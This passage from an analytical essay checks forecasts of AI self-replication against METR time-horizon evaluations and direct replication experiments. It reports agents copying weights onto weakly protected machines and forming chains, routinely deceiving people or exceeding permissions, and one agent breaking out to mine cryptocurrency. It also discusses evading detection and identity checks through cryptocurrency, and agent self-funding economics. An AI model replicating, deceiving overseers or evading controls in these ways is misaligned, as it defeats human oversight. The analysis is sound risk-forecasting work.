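So the verdict could still be right even if the bound was wrong. An agent with a 30-hour horizon would still face the same opposition, and would probably still do worse in practice than on the benchmark.

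### What the forecast took on trust

The bound depends on how METR scored cheating. Its monitor for detecting cheating had caught 95% of known examples from other models. When METR counted the confirmed cases of cheating as successes instead of failures and removed the seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR thought this was still far from concerning.

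The estimate of 5 hours 15 minutes reasonably describes what the model could do in November, but it would have been a poor starting point for a 20-hour bound. Doubling every four months, it would reach about 17 hours 40 minutes after seven months. The top of its interval, 17.4 hours, would pass 20 hours in less than a month. The 20-hour bound therefore depends on the stricter scoring being right.

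A model could also score too low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise its tests. METR examined 81 transcripts showing the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming to hide its abilities. It called this evidence weak and relied more on the result's agreement with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI's developers expected.

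OpenAI supplied several other assumptions. It told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results;
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. An error in them could greatly change the calculated bound. For example, if OpenAI had an undisclosed tool that doubled the model's horizon, the bound for April would have been nearly 27 hours.

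OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. The two organisations informally understood that this review was to protect confidential information, and METR states that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

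METR also did the work quickly. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report two days later.

### Scoring the forecast

METR forecast that, unless the trend broke, no agent OpenAI developed by mid-May 2026 would have a 50% horizon above 20 hours on the original task suite. Nobody can score this forecast exactly, because METR's tracker has values on that suite only for models up to November 2025. Its values for later models come from the newer suite, Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the newer suite, so an OpenAI model that stays below 20 hours there would probably have done so on the original suite too.

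The original suite could hardly have shown that the forecast was wrong. Even METR's composite agent, built from the best result on each task, had reached at most 15 hours 35 minutes, so a measurement of 20 hours would have been hard to trust.

Some of the available values for OpenAI's later models come from weak sources. The news site aigazine gives GPT-5.3-Codex a horizon of roughly 6.5 hours. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which is labelled as AI-generated, reports 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under the standard rules. The table gives the dates when METR added the first two models to its tracker and the date when it published its evaluation of the third.

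| OpenAI model | Date | Standard scoring | Cheating counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February 2026 | about 6.5 h, before the March correction | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 April 2026 | 5.7 h | 13 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 11.3 h (5–40 h) | over 270 h |

If these figures are right, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 were both well below the bound. In five months, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 4.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. GPT-5.4's horizon of 5.7 hours is between the two. Even with cheating counted as success, its horizon was just under the calculated 13 hours 25 minutes. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which METR added on 4 February. Its horizon was also below 20 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 held the record later that month with a horizon of less than 20 hours.

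GPT-5.6 Sol came too late for the forecast, but it is still relevant because the November method allows for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days before METR published its evaluation. If so, that model existed by 27 April. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under standard scoring is below both bounds, but the interval extends to 40 hours, and METR doesn't consider any of its figures for the model robust.

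The forecast therefore probably held for the public OpenAI models that METR measured. But the record is incomplete. METR lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon, and warns against treating its tracker as a full list of the most capable models. Nobody has published horizons for OpenAI's unreleased models either, though the forecast was meant to cover them.

One success is weak evidence that the method is reliable. A 97.5% bound should hold 39 times in 40, but a method whose bounds held only four times in five would also usually pass a single test.

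#### Anthropic's models

Anthropic's results suggest that the forecast was a weaker guide to the field as a whole. In February 2026, three months after the forecast, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker. The model's horizon is now put at about 12 hours, close to the forecast's upper bound for OpenAI's models in April. On 8 May, still within the six months, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".

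Claude Mythos Preview's result of 16 hours does not formally contradict the forecast, which was about OpenAI's models on a different task suite. It is also below the forecast's figure of 20 hours. If the model had gained as much from the change of suite as GPT-5 did, its 16 hours would correspond to about 10 hours on the original suite.

However, 16 hours is only a lower bound, so the true horizon could already have been above 20 hours. Six months earlier, 20 hours had looked like a cautious limit for one of the leading developers. By May, METR could no longer confirm that the best agent was below that limit, because the suite could not reliably measure horizons that long.

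A bound for one developer is also less reliable as a bound on the best agent from any developer, which is what a forecast of when any agent could replicate needs. If four developers each had an independent 2.5% chance of exceeding their own bound, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10%. It would be lower if the same errors affected all four, but higher if the others started ahead of OpenAI, as Anthropic did. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added a month after the forecast, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, more than twice as long as GPT-5's.

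### Later judgements on rogue agents

METR is not known to have renewed its verdict on rogue replication since the six months ended. The next OpenAI model it evaluated, according to the list in METR's *Featured Research*, was GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement, but did not mention rogue replication. METR still used the long-term trend, along with benchmark scores from OpenAI, but set no upper bound on future horizons. OpenAI again had the right to review and approve the text.

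The closest thing to a successor is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, exactly six months after the forecast. It assesses whether the most capable agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including unreleased ones, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Unlike in rogue replication, the agents could run on the company's own computers, without having to earn money or rent servers. In both cases, though, they have to avoid being found and shut down.

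METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR's evidence was much broader than a time horizon. It included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

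This supports the last step of the November argument but undermines an earlier one. Rogue replication depends heavily on the skills that METR found weak, so the judgement that active opposition would stop these agents looks sound. But 20 hours was a poor guide to the longest software project an agent could finish. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they have completed examples that would take people weeks. That resembles rebuilding a Flash game, a task METR had expected on-trend agents to fail more often than not.

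The May assessment also covers motive, which the November one left out. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the tasks or appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR says that this project let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is partly because the conclusion is about agents that already existed, so it doesn't depend on a trend continuing. The conclusion also goes out of date sooner, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

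The companies had less control over this publication than OpenAI had in November. They could not veto it, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

By November 2026, METR's recommended risk assessment for developers no longer named rogue replication as a separate subject. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into alignment, control (whether internal agents could get away with serious harm) and the acceleration of AI research. Its overview sets no time horizon below which an agent counts as safe. It also links to a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which readers can check for a newer verdict.

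METR has not announced that it has abandoned horizon bounds, but after the GPT-5 evaluation, its *Progress Report* (2025) warned that the approach would take considerable work to extend as models rapidly became more capable. A rough repeat of the calculation in May 2026 shows why. Six months plus the 60-day shift is eight months, or two doublings at four months each. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours would grow to 64, and the top of its interval would grow from 55 hours to 220. A bound of 220 hours is longer than the one-month benchmark and eleven times the limit that METR had considered low-risk, so it could not support the same conclusion.

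## Checking the projection against direct tests of replication

Several groups have told agents to replicate, or to do parts of the job, and counted how often the agents succeeded. Forecasters can use these results to check a date projected from the horizon trend. If the time horizon predicts replication, agents with longer horizons should pass more replication tests. Replication events should also happen in order of the horizons they require, each at about the time the best agents reach that horizon.

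Rising replication scores are weak evidence that horizons predict the ability to replicate. AI models have improved at almost everything since 2023, so the scores would probably have risen alongside horizons even if the two were barely connected. Comparisons between models of about the same age are more informative, and the horizon of the best agents when they first reached a milestone is too. Researchers also remove obstacles to make their tests safe and repeatable, so agents may pass a test well before they could do the same thing outside it.

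### Tests of separate skills

In April 2025, AISI ran five leading models on RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 families when given ten tries at each task, and on nine when only the hardest variants counted. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract model weights from behind simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting deployments. AISI concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

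Allowing ten tries raises the score considerably. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds at a task 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. A high RepliBench score therefore means much more for an agent that can safely retry.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over a longer period. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. These are success rates on separate, simplified tasks from all four of RepliBench's domains, not on full attempts at replication. The institute thought models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

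Software skills improved at a similar pace. The success rate on the institute's own software tasks that take an expert at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

The institute doesn't name the models behind its replication scores, but we can make a rough comparison with METR's horizons if we assume the models matched GPT-4 in March 2023 (3.5 minutes) and GPT-5 in August 2025 (3 hours 34 minutes). On that assumption, the horizon grew 61-fold while the success rate on the replication tasks rose from 5% to 60%, which is about a 28-fold increase in the odds of success. On METR's logistic curve, this gives a slope β of 0.81, close to the 0.86 in the earlier example for o3. It also implies that the replication tasks were, on average, about as hard for the models as software tasks that take a person a little over two hours.

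This mildly supports using horizons to predict the component skills. A curve with two parameters can always fit two points, so only the slope could have been wrong here, and the two percentages are only bounds.

The average also hides differences between stages. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get a copy running on a new machine and keep access to it. An agent must complete those later stages for every kind of replication except the most heavily assisted.

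### Tests of the whole sequence

Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could combine the stages. They made over 1,000 runs and published the results in May 2026. In each run, the agent received one instruction and then worked without human help. The target computer had a single deliberate weakness, no defences, and the processors and disk space needed to run the model. Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones, from finding the target to getting an answer from the new copy.

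The table shows four of the commercial models in order of their measured horizons. All four installed copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, not of themselves. The intervals are calculated from the number of runs, with the same statistical method that Air and colleagues used.

| Model | 50% horizon | Runs with a working copy | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 0 of 47 | 0% (0–8%) |
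| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 6 of 37 | 16% (8–31%) |
| GPT-5.4 | about 5 h 40 min | 12 of 36 | 33% (20–50%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 29 of 36 | 81% (65–90%) |

The success rates rise in the same order as the horizons. Four models would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive. The order of the horizons is also uncertain, because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly equal horizons, the figure for GPT-5.4 comes from a weak source, and only the Claude Opus 4.6 value is known to include METR's March correction. Two older results fit this pattern less well. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, produced a working copy in 2 of 36 runs, while GPT-5.1, released six months later, produced none in 85.

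#### A steeper rise than METR's curve predicts

The horizon grew by a factor of 2.25 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With a slope of 0.86, METR's curve predicts that this would raise a 16% success rate to 28%, but the observed rate was 81%.

METR's curve averages over easy and hard tasks, and success on any single task can rise much more abruptly. On the average curve, success rises from 10% to 90% over more than seven doublings of the horizon. At the rate implied by the two Claude models, the same rise would take less than two doublings, or about seven months if the horizon doubles every four months.

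Two models are far too few to establish that rate, and much of the jump comes from one step, getting the copy to answer requests after starting the server software. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at this step 23% of the time, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster should still be prepared for a particular replication event to go from rare to routine within a year, even though average benchmark performance changes more slowly.

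Air and colleagues' milestones also show which skill was improving. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights across in only eight. Later Claude models couldn't improve on the intrusion, but they got better at the system administration that followed, which resembles the software work in METR's task suite. This may be why horizons predicted the results so well. If the targets had been properly defended, more of the outcomes would have depended on the intrusion, and horizons might have predicted them less well.

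#### Open-weight models

The open-weight models in the experiment copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre processor, produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs (33%), the same rate as GPT-5.4. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 47 (19%). A newer generation helped more than a larger size. Qwen3.5-35B failed in all 25 runs, while Qwen3.6-35B, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31.

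These results are harder to reconcile with the horizon trend. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were about eight months behind closed ones on METR's horizons. If that was still true in spring 2026, the best open-weight models had horizons similar to GPT-5's. But GPT-5 failed every time, while Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its runs.

The agent program is probably part of the explanation. The commercial models did everything in one session, but Air and colleagues divided the Qwen models' work between two agents because the open-weight models would otherwise have run out of space for text. The agent copying the model therefore started with an empty memory. Even so, most of the Qwen models' failures after the handover came from full memory or timed-out transfers, which a better agent program might prevent without changing the model. A forecaster who relies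 only on the model's horizon would miss that improvement.

#### Copies that make copies

To spread between machines, each copy must repeat the process. Air and colleagues tested this by letting copies of Qwen3.5-122B attack further targets, each with a different weakness. The success rate was 19% for the original agent, 9% for its copy and 6% for the copy's copy. All three had the same weights, so the decline may reflect differences between the targets, or the fact that each copy ran on a machine that an agent had set up.

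In most of these runs, the researchers' software saved the state of the new machine and started the next attack from it. When the agent had to launch its successor itself, it produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

Air and colleagues also ran one chain without such help. Starting from a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three more machines and ended up running in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still able to continue. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often chains would succeed. If each step had an independent 33% chance of success, three in a row would succeed about one time in 27.

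With a 6% chance of success per attempt, a population of copies would still grow if each copy lasted for more than about 16 attempts. Each replication in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy would have to survive for 8 to 16 hours if failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones.

All these rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Refusals were common. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first target and 78% at the third. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate at the third target from 6% to 1.4%. It also lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%, and Qwen3.6-27B's to 27%.

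Which figure to use depends on the forecast. Air and colleagues point out that anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so the higher rates are the better guide to what someone could do deliberately. The lower rates are the better guide for an unmodified agent acting alone, because a copy that refuses to continue ends the chain just as a crash would.

#### Soft targets

Security specialists objected mainly to the targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, told *The Guardian* that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he considered the work valuable but thought the results would look much less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

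In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because it would need too much computing power. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

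Air and colleagues accept much of this. They told the agent where the target was and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, and they did not test this step. The 81% is therefore the chance of success once an agent has found a suitable and almost undefended machine.

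### Copying onto household devices

AI agents could copy themselves to many more machines if they did not need a data-centre processor. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman testing whether small models could run on cheap internet-connected devices and spread between them.

To test whether the devices could run a model, the researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an attempt that required the model to write 100,000 tokens would take three days. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that a smaller model, with nine billion parameters,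 ran on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried.

The researchers tested spreading separately on a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 38% to 96%. The simulated devices had no login protection, and Anthropic describes the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

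Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the full test, and names Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.5-9B among the other models tested. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic therefore had small models that could run on the devices and a stronger one that could spread in simulation, but none that could do both. It did not show an AI system spreading autonomously across real household devices.

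These results seem to conflict with those of Air and colleagues, whose Qwen3.6-27B, also below 30 billion parameters, had completed the whole sequence five months earlier. But the machines were very different. Air and colleagues' agent had to break in, but it then found a processor powerful enough to run the model. Anthropic made the intrusion trivial, and small models still struggled. The claim that models under 30 billion parameters can replicate therefore holds in only one of the two tests, and a forecast about small models has to specify the hardware.

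#### The projection for the end of 2026

Anthropic also forecast that small models will reach the ability needed for this kind of replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* describes this as a rough projection.

Like a horizon forecast, the method uses a current level, a growth rate and a required level. But it extends a trend in what small models can do, whereas METR's trend follows the best models of any size. So Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon is little help in predicting when a model that fits on a few TV boxes will be able to spread.

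Anthropic's required level has better support than a required horizon because it is based on which models passed a test. But the test was easy, and better-protected devices would probably require a more capable model. The level is therefore a minimum, and the projected date is more likely to be too early than too late.

It is also somewhat unclear what event the date refers to. The Straits Times reports that small replicators based on their own weights would follow soon after the end of 2026. This suggests that the year-end date refers to agents that spread without carrying their weights, much as Air and colleagues' commercial models installed something other than themselves.

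As of November 2026, the projection's deadline had not passed. La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical that month, and no small model is known to have passed the full test. The fairest check would be to rerun the same test at the end of December with the best models under 30 billion parameters. If one of them reached all eight simulated devices in most of its trials, Anthropic would have been right about the ability. A model spreading through real homes would be much stronger evidence than the projection requires.

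Even a successful replicator of this kind might grow slowly. NDTV quotes Zhou and Freeman as expecting a doubling time of days. They add that no "full rogue replicator" exists yet, although agents are getting better at the individual steps.

### The horizon at which each event happened

Forecasters can use the tests to estimate roughly how capable agents were when they first achieved each event, which they could not do with the horizon trend.

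| Event | Best direct evidence | Horizon of the agents involved |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted copying | Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts | Probably under an hour |
| Spread between weakly protected machines | Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working Qwen model in 81% of runs; Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% and completed a chain of three | Between about 5 and 12 hours for even odds, judging by the Claude models |
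| Self-sustaining operation | Tests of separate skills only | Unknown |
| Rogue replication | No complete test | Over 20 hours, on METR's judgement |

So far, the events have happened in the expected order. This is a weak test of the horizon method. Each event requires most of what the previous one did, so anyone using common sense would have predicted the same order.

In 2025, a forecaster might have taken the one-month benchmark of 167 hours as the horizon required for any kind of replication. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029. For spread between weakly protected machines, that forecast would have been more than three years too late, because Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could already do most of what such spread requires.

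Most of the error comes from setting the required horizon at 167 hours. The old doubling time, which turned out to be too long, contributed far less. A straight line between the two Claude models, on the scale of METR's logistic curve, crosses 50% at a horizon of about 8 hours. Reaching that from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would take 2.1 doublings. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had measured, this gives the end of June 2026, about five months after the real date instead of three years. Nobody could have made this forecast in 2025, since the 8 hours come from the experiment itself.

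A forecaster could make the opposite mistake by applying the 8-hour figure to rogue replication. The best agents passed 8 hours in February 2026, but METR assessed them that spring and concluded that they could not keep a large rogue deployment going against determined opposition. The required horizons for the four events range from under an hour to more than 20 hours. That is more than four doublings, or at least 17 months at four months per doubling, so a forecaster cannot use one required horizon for all four.

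Even for spread between machines, the 8-hour figure applies only to commercial models that install someone else's weights on an undefended computer with a suitable processor, and only to a 50% success rate. A lower rate can be enough for a chain, as Qwen3.6-27B has already achieved one with one success in three.

### How strong the evidence is

A review by Uuk and colleagues, published in October 2026, can help weigh these tests. Three of its authors separately judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered the whole ability, and would hold outside the laboratory, and a majority vote settled each score. For autonomous replication, they assessed the work by Pan and colleagues as evidence for the ability and RepliBench as evidence against it. Both scored "reasonable" for measuring the right thing and "proceed with caution" for covering the whole ability and for holding outside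 the laboratory.

The overall rating was "Speculative" because there was one study on each side. It would have stayed the same under stricter scoring and risen to "Weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. Uuk and colleagues note that the two studies are complementary, since RepliBench tests many separate skills and Pan and colleagues tested fewer steps in combination. Neither study showed an agent sustaining itself across a realistic series of obstacles.

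The search for studies ended in August 2025, so the rating doesn't include the experiments by Air and colleagues or Anthropic. Others can score newer work by the same rules. If both experiments received the same rating as Pan and colleagues' study, three studies would support the ability and one would count against it, and the overall rating would probably rise to "Weakly plausible". It could not rise to "Highly plausible", because the rules don't allow that rating when any study counts against the ability, even weakly.

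The review's rules have a drawback when models are improving quickly, because under them an old failure and a new success count as conflicting evidence about a single question. RepliBench's negative result concerned the models of early 2025, so a 2026 model that succeeds does not contradict it. For forecasting, the two results are points on a trend. On a subset of the same tests, the best scores had already passed 60% by the summer of 2025.

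Its concern about realism still applies to the newer experiments. Air and colleagues used undefended targets, and Anthropic used simulated devices without login protection. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, since a test of replication would mean releasing an agent that might succeed. The evidence for assisted copying and for spread between weakly protected machines is fairly direct, but forecasts of self-sustaining operation and rogue replication will probably have to rely on partial tests until one of them happens.

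## Allowing for real-world conditions

No published test has required an agent to earn enough to cover its running costs or to survive a determined effort to remove it. A forecast of self-sustaining operation or rogue replication therefore has to extrapolate from a task suite to conditions the suite doesn't include. Most of the differences make the real task harder, which pushes the forecast date later, but several make it easier.

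The size of the shift depends on whether a difference shortens every agent's horizon by the same factor or slows the growth of horizons. Kwa and colleagues compared the two, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Agents would reach the one-month horizon 0.6 years later if real horizons were half as long as measured ones, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

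### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder than benchmark work. A task gets one point for each factor it has. The factors include a limited resource that the agent can't replace, an environment that changes even when the agent does nothing, mistakes that can't be undone, opponents who exploit weak play, and the lack of any way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The average was 3.2 points, and no task had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

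Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain.

We can express this penalty as a change in horizon. On METR's logistic curve, with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, an agent's success rate falls from 50% to 42% when a task becomes about one and a half times as long. One point of messiness is therefore equivalent to about half a doubling in task length, or two months of progress if horizons double every four months. A task with 8 points is 4.8 points messier than average, which would lower a 50% success rate to 11%. To get back to 50%, an agent would need a horizon about 11 times as long.

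Rogue replication would probably score at least 10 for messiness. The agent's money can run out, a closed account may stay closed, and if its server disappears, the agent may not be able to tell whether it made a mistake or the machine failed. The straight-line penalty can't be used at that level, because it would turn a 50% success rate into a negative one. Assisted copying scores much lower, because the agent can check its work and start again, and nobody interferes. A forecaster therefore needs little or no correction for messiness in that case.

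Success rates grew similarly on messy and clean tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy group. This suggests that messiness shortens horizons by a roughly constant factor, at least for messiness scores up to 8 points.

The penalty may also be too large for newer models, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time. Messiness also doesn't always hurt agents. In one experiment, they took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had led o1 to search for a report title that didn't quite match the real one.

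### Staying a newcomer

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's internal software fixes, which were real work that METR needed done. Maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would a colleague's work. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools, while the AI models had that knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the code. Even so, the models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times.

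This matters most for upkeep over months. A human administrator gets faster as she learns a system, but an agent that remembers little from one session to the next stays a newcomer. If a system needs an hour of an experienced administrator's time each week, ninety days of upkeep takes her 13 hours, but would take 65 to 234 hours at the contractors' pace. An agent that keeps good notes could narrow this gap. But Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that small errors accumulate because agents build on their own earlier output, and that an agent's attempts to improve itself can break things that used to work.

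The vending-machine failures that METR reported in November 2025 show the gap between benchmarks and practice. Running a vending machine is a relevant test because an agent that paid its own way would also have to run some kind of business. METR also cites its study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, who gained little or no productivity from AI even on short tasks, although agents already had horizons of about an hour. Both examples are good evidence that benchmarks overstated what agents could do at the time, but they involve agents from 2025 or earlier and don't show how large the gap is for agents with horizons of 16 hours or more.

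### Opponents and obstacles

An agent with plenty of money can still lose everything if it runs on an account that requires a verified identity, because the provider can close the account. The models AISI tested in early 2025 had trouble passing identity checks. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent could avoid these checks by using cryptocurrency. Anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend from a cryptocurrency wallet, and some services that sell access to models or cloud computing accept this form of payment. Identity checks therefore limit which companies an agent can use, and the delay they cause depends on how many sellers accept anonymous payment.

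Even if it can pay, an agent has to avoid detection. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. An agent that relies on a frontier model has to send every step of its reasoning to one of a few cloud providers, and the experts had most confidence in monitoring that traffic. However, the companies that can see the traffic are not the ones looking for rogue agents, and outsiders would struggle to spot an agent copying itself between machines unless regulators gave them access to data. Agents on local machines leave even fewer traces. Bollinger and colleagues could not check their methods against real cases, because nobody had confirmed any.

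The size of the weights is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. According to Live Science, one model in Air and colleagues' experiment had a weight file of about 119 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, or 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Security specialists told Live Science that a transfer this large would look suspicious on a monitored company network. An agent built on an open-weight model could avoid sending the file by having the new machine download it from a public website, as developers do every day.

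### Covering the running costs

Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for an agent that pays its own way as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs over the same period are those of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by writing and publishing over 2,000 blog posts. Suppose an agent with that income rents one H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, put the spot price at $2.82 an hour in March 2026. At that price, a week's rent is $474, so the agent would lose about $274 a week before any other costs.

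Other prices give different results. The first row of the table uses the running cost that Qu and colleagues quote for MiniMax M2.5, which is cheap to run. The two medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks prices at 75 providers.

| What the agent pays for | Price per hour | Cost per week | Left from $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running MiniMax M2.5 | about $1 | $168 | $32 |
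| Median processor from 2020–2023, November 2026 | $1.60 | $269 | −$69 |
| H100, March 2026 | $2.82 | $474 | −$274 |
| Median processor from 2024 or later, November 2026 | $5.45 | $916 | −$716 |

The agent breaks even at $1.19 an hour. Renting an old processor would cost slightly less, because the median hourly rent for the oldest group fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Newer processors have become more expensive. The median for the newest group was only $2.12 in October 2024, though Sarı notes that the mix of listings changes from month to month. Processors may also be scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster of them to buying drugs. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model with 119 gigabytes of weights would need at least two. Renting two would cost $948 a week.

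The income figure is less reliable than the prices. It comes from a single case, is about ten cents a post, and depends on a platform that could stop paying. Freelance work would pay more if agents could do it. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which one of the leading agents completed 2.5%. If each attempt used ten hours on an H100, at a cost of $28, an agent would need to charge $1,128 per completed job to break even at that success rate, or $113 at a success rate of 25%.

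Computing costs may not be the main obstacle to earning money this way. In Kwa and colleagues' tests, over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer paid $144 an hour would earn for the same task. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, an agent paid at the engineer's rate could break even on such tasks with one success in ten. But it would have to find clients willing to hire a seller they can't identify and to accept nine failures for each success.

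To multiply, an agent has to earn more than it spends. If it saved the $32 weekly surplus from the first row, it could pay for a copy's first week, which costs $168, about every five weeks. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is that agents start copies faster than people take them down. At this rate of saving, the population would shrink if hosting companies closed more than about one account in five each week.

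An agent that takes over other people's computers pays no rent, but it has to find new machines as fast as it loses old ones. The owner of a hijacked H100 loses computing time worth $474 a week, which is a good reason to investigate. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and used computing power without permission to mine cryptocurrency.

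METR's standard for rogue replication requires an agent to defend its resources against fraud-prevention teams and the police, so one profitable week is not enough. An agent might earn more from crime than from writing blog posts, but crime would also give more people a reason to look for the agent. A forecaster who counts criminal income should therefore also count the extra losses it brings.

### What could bring the date forward

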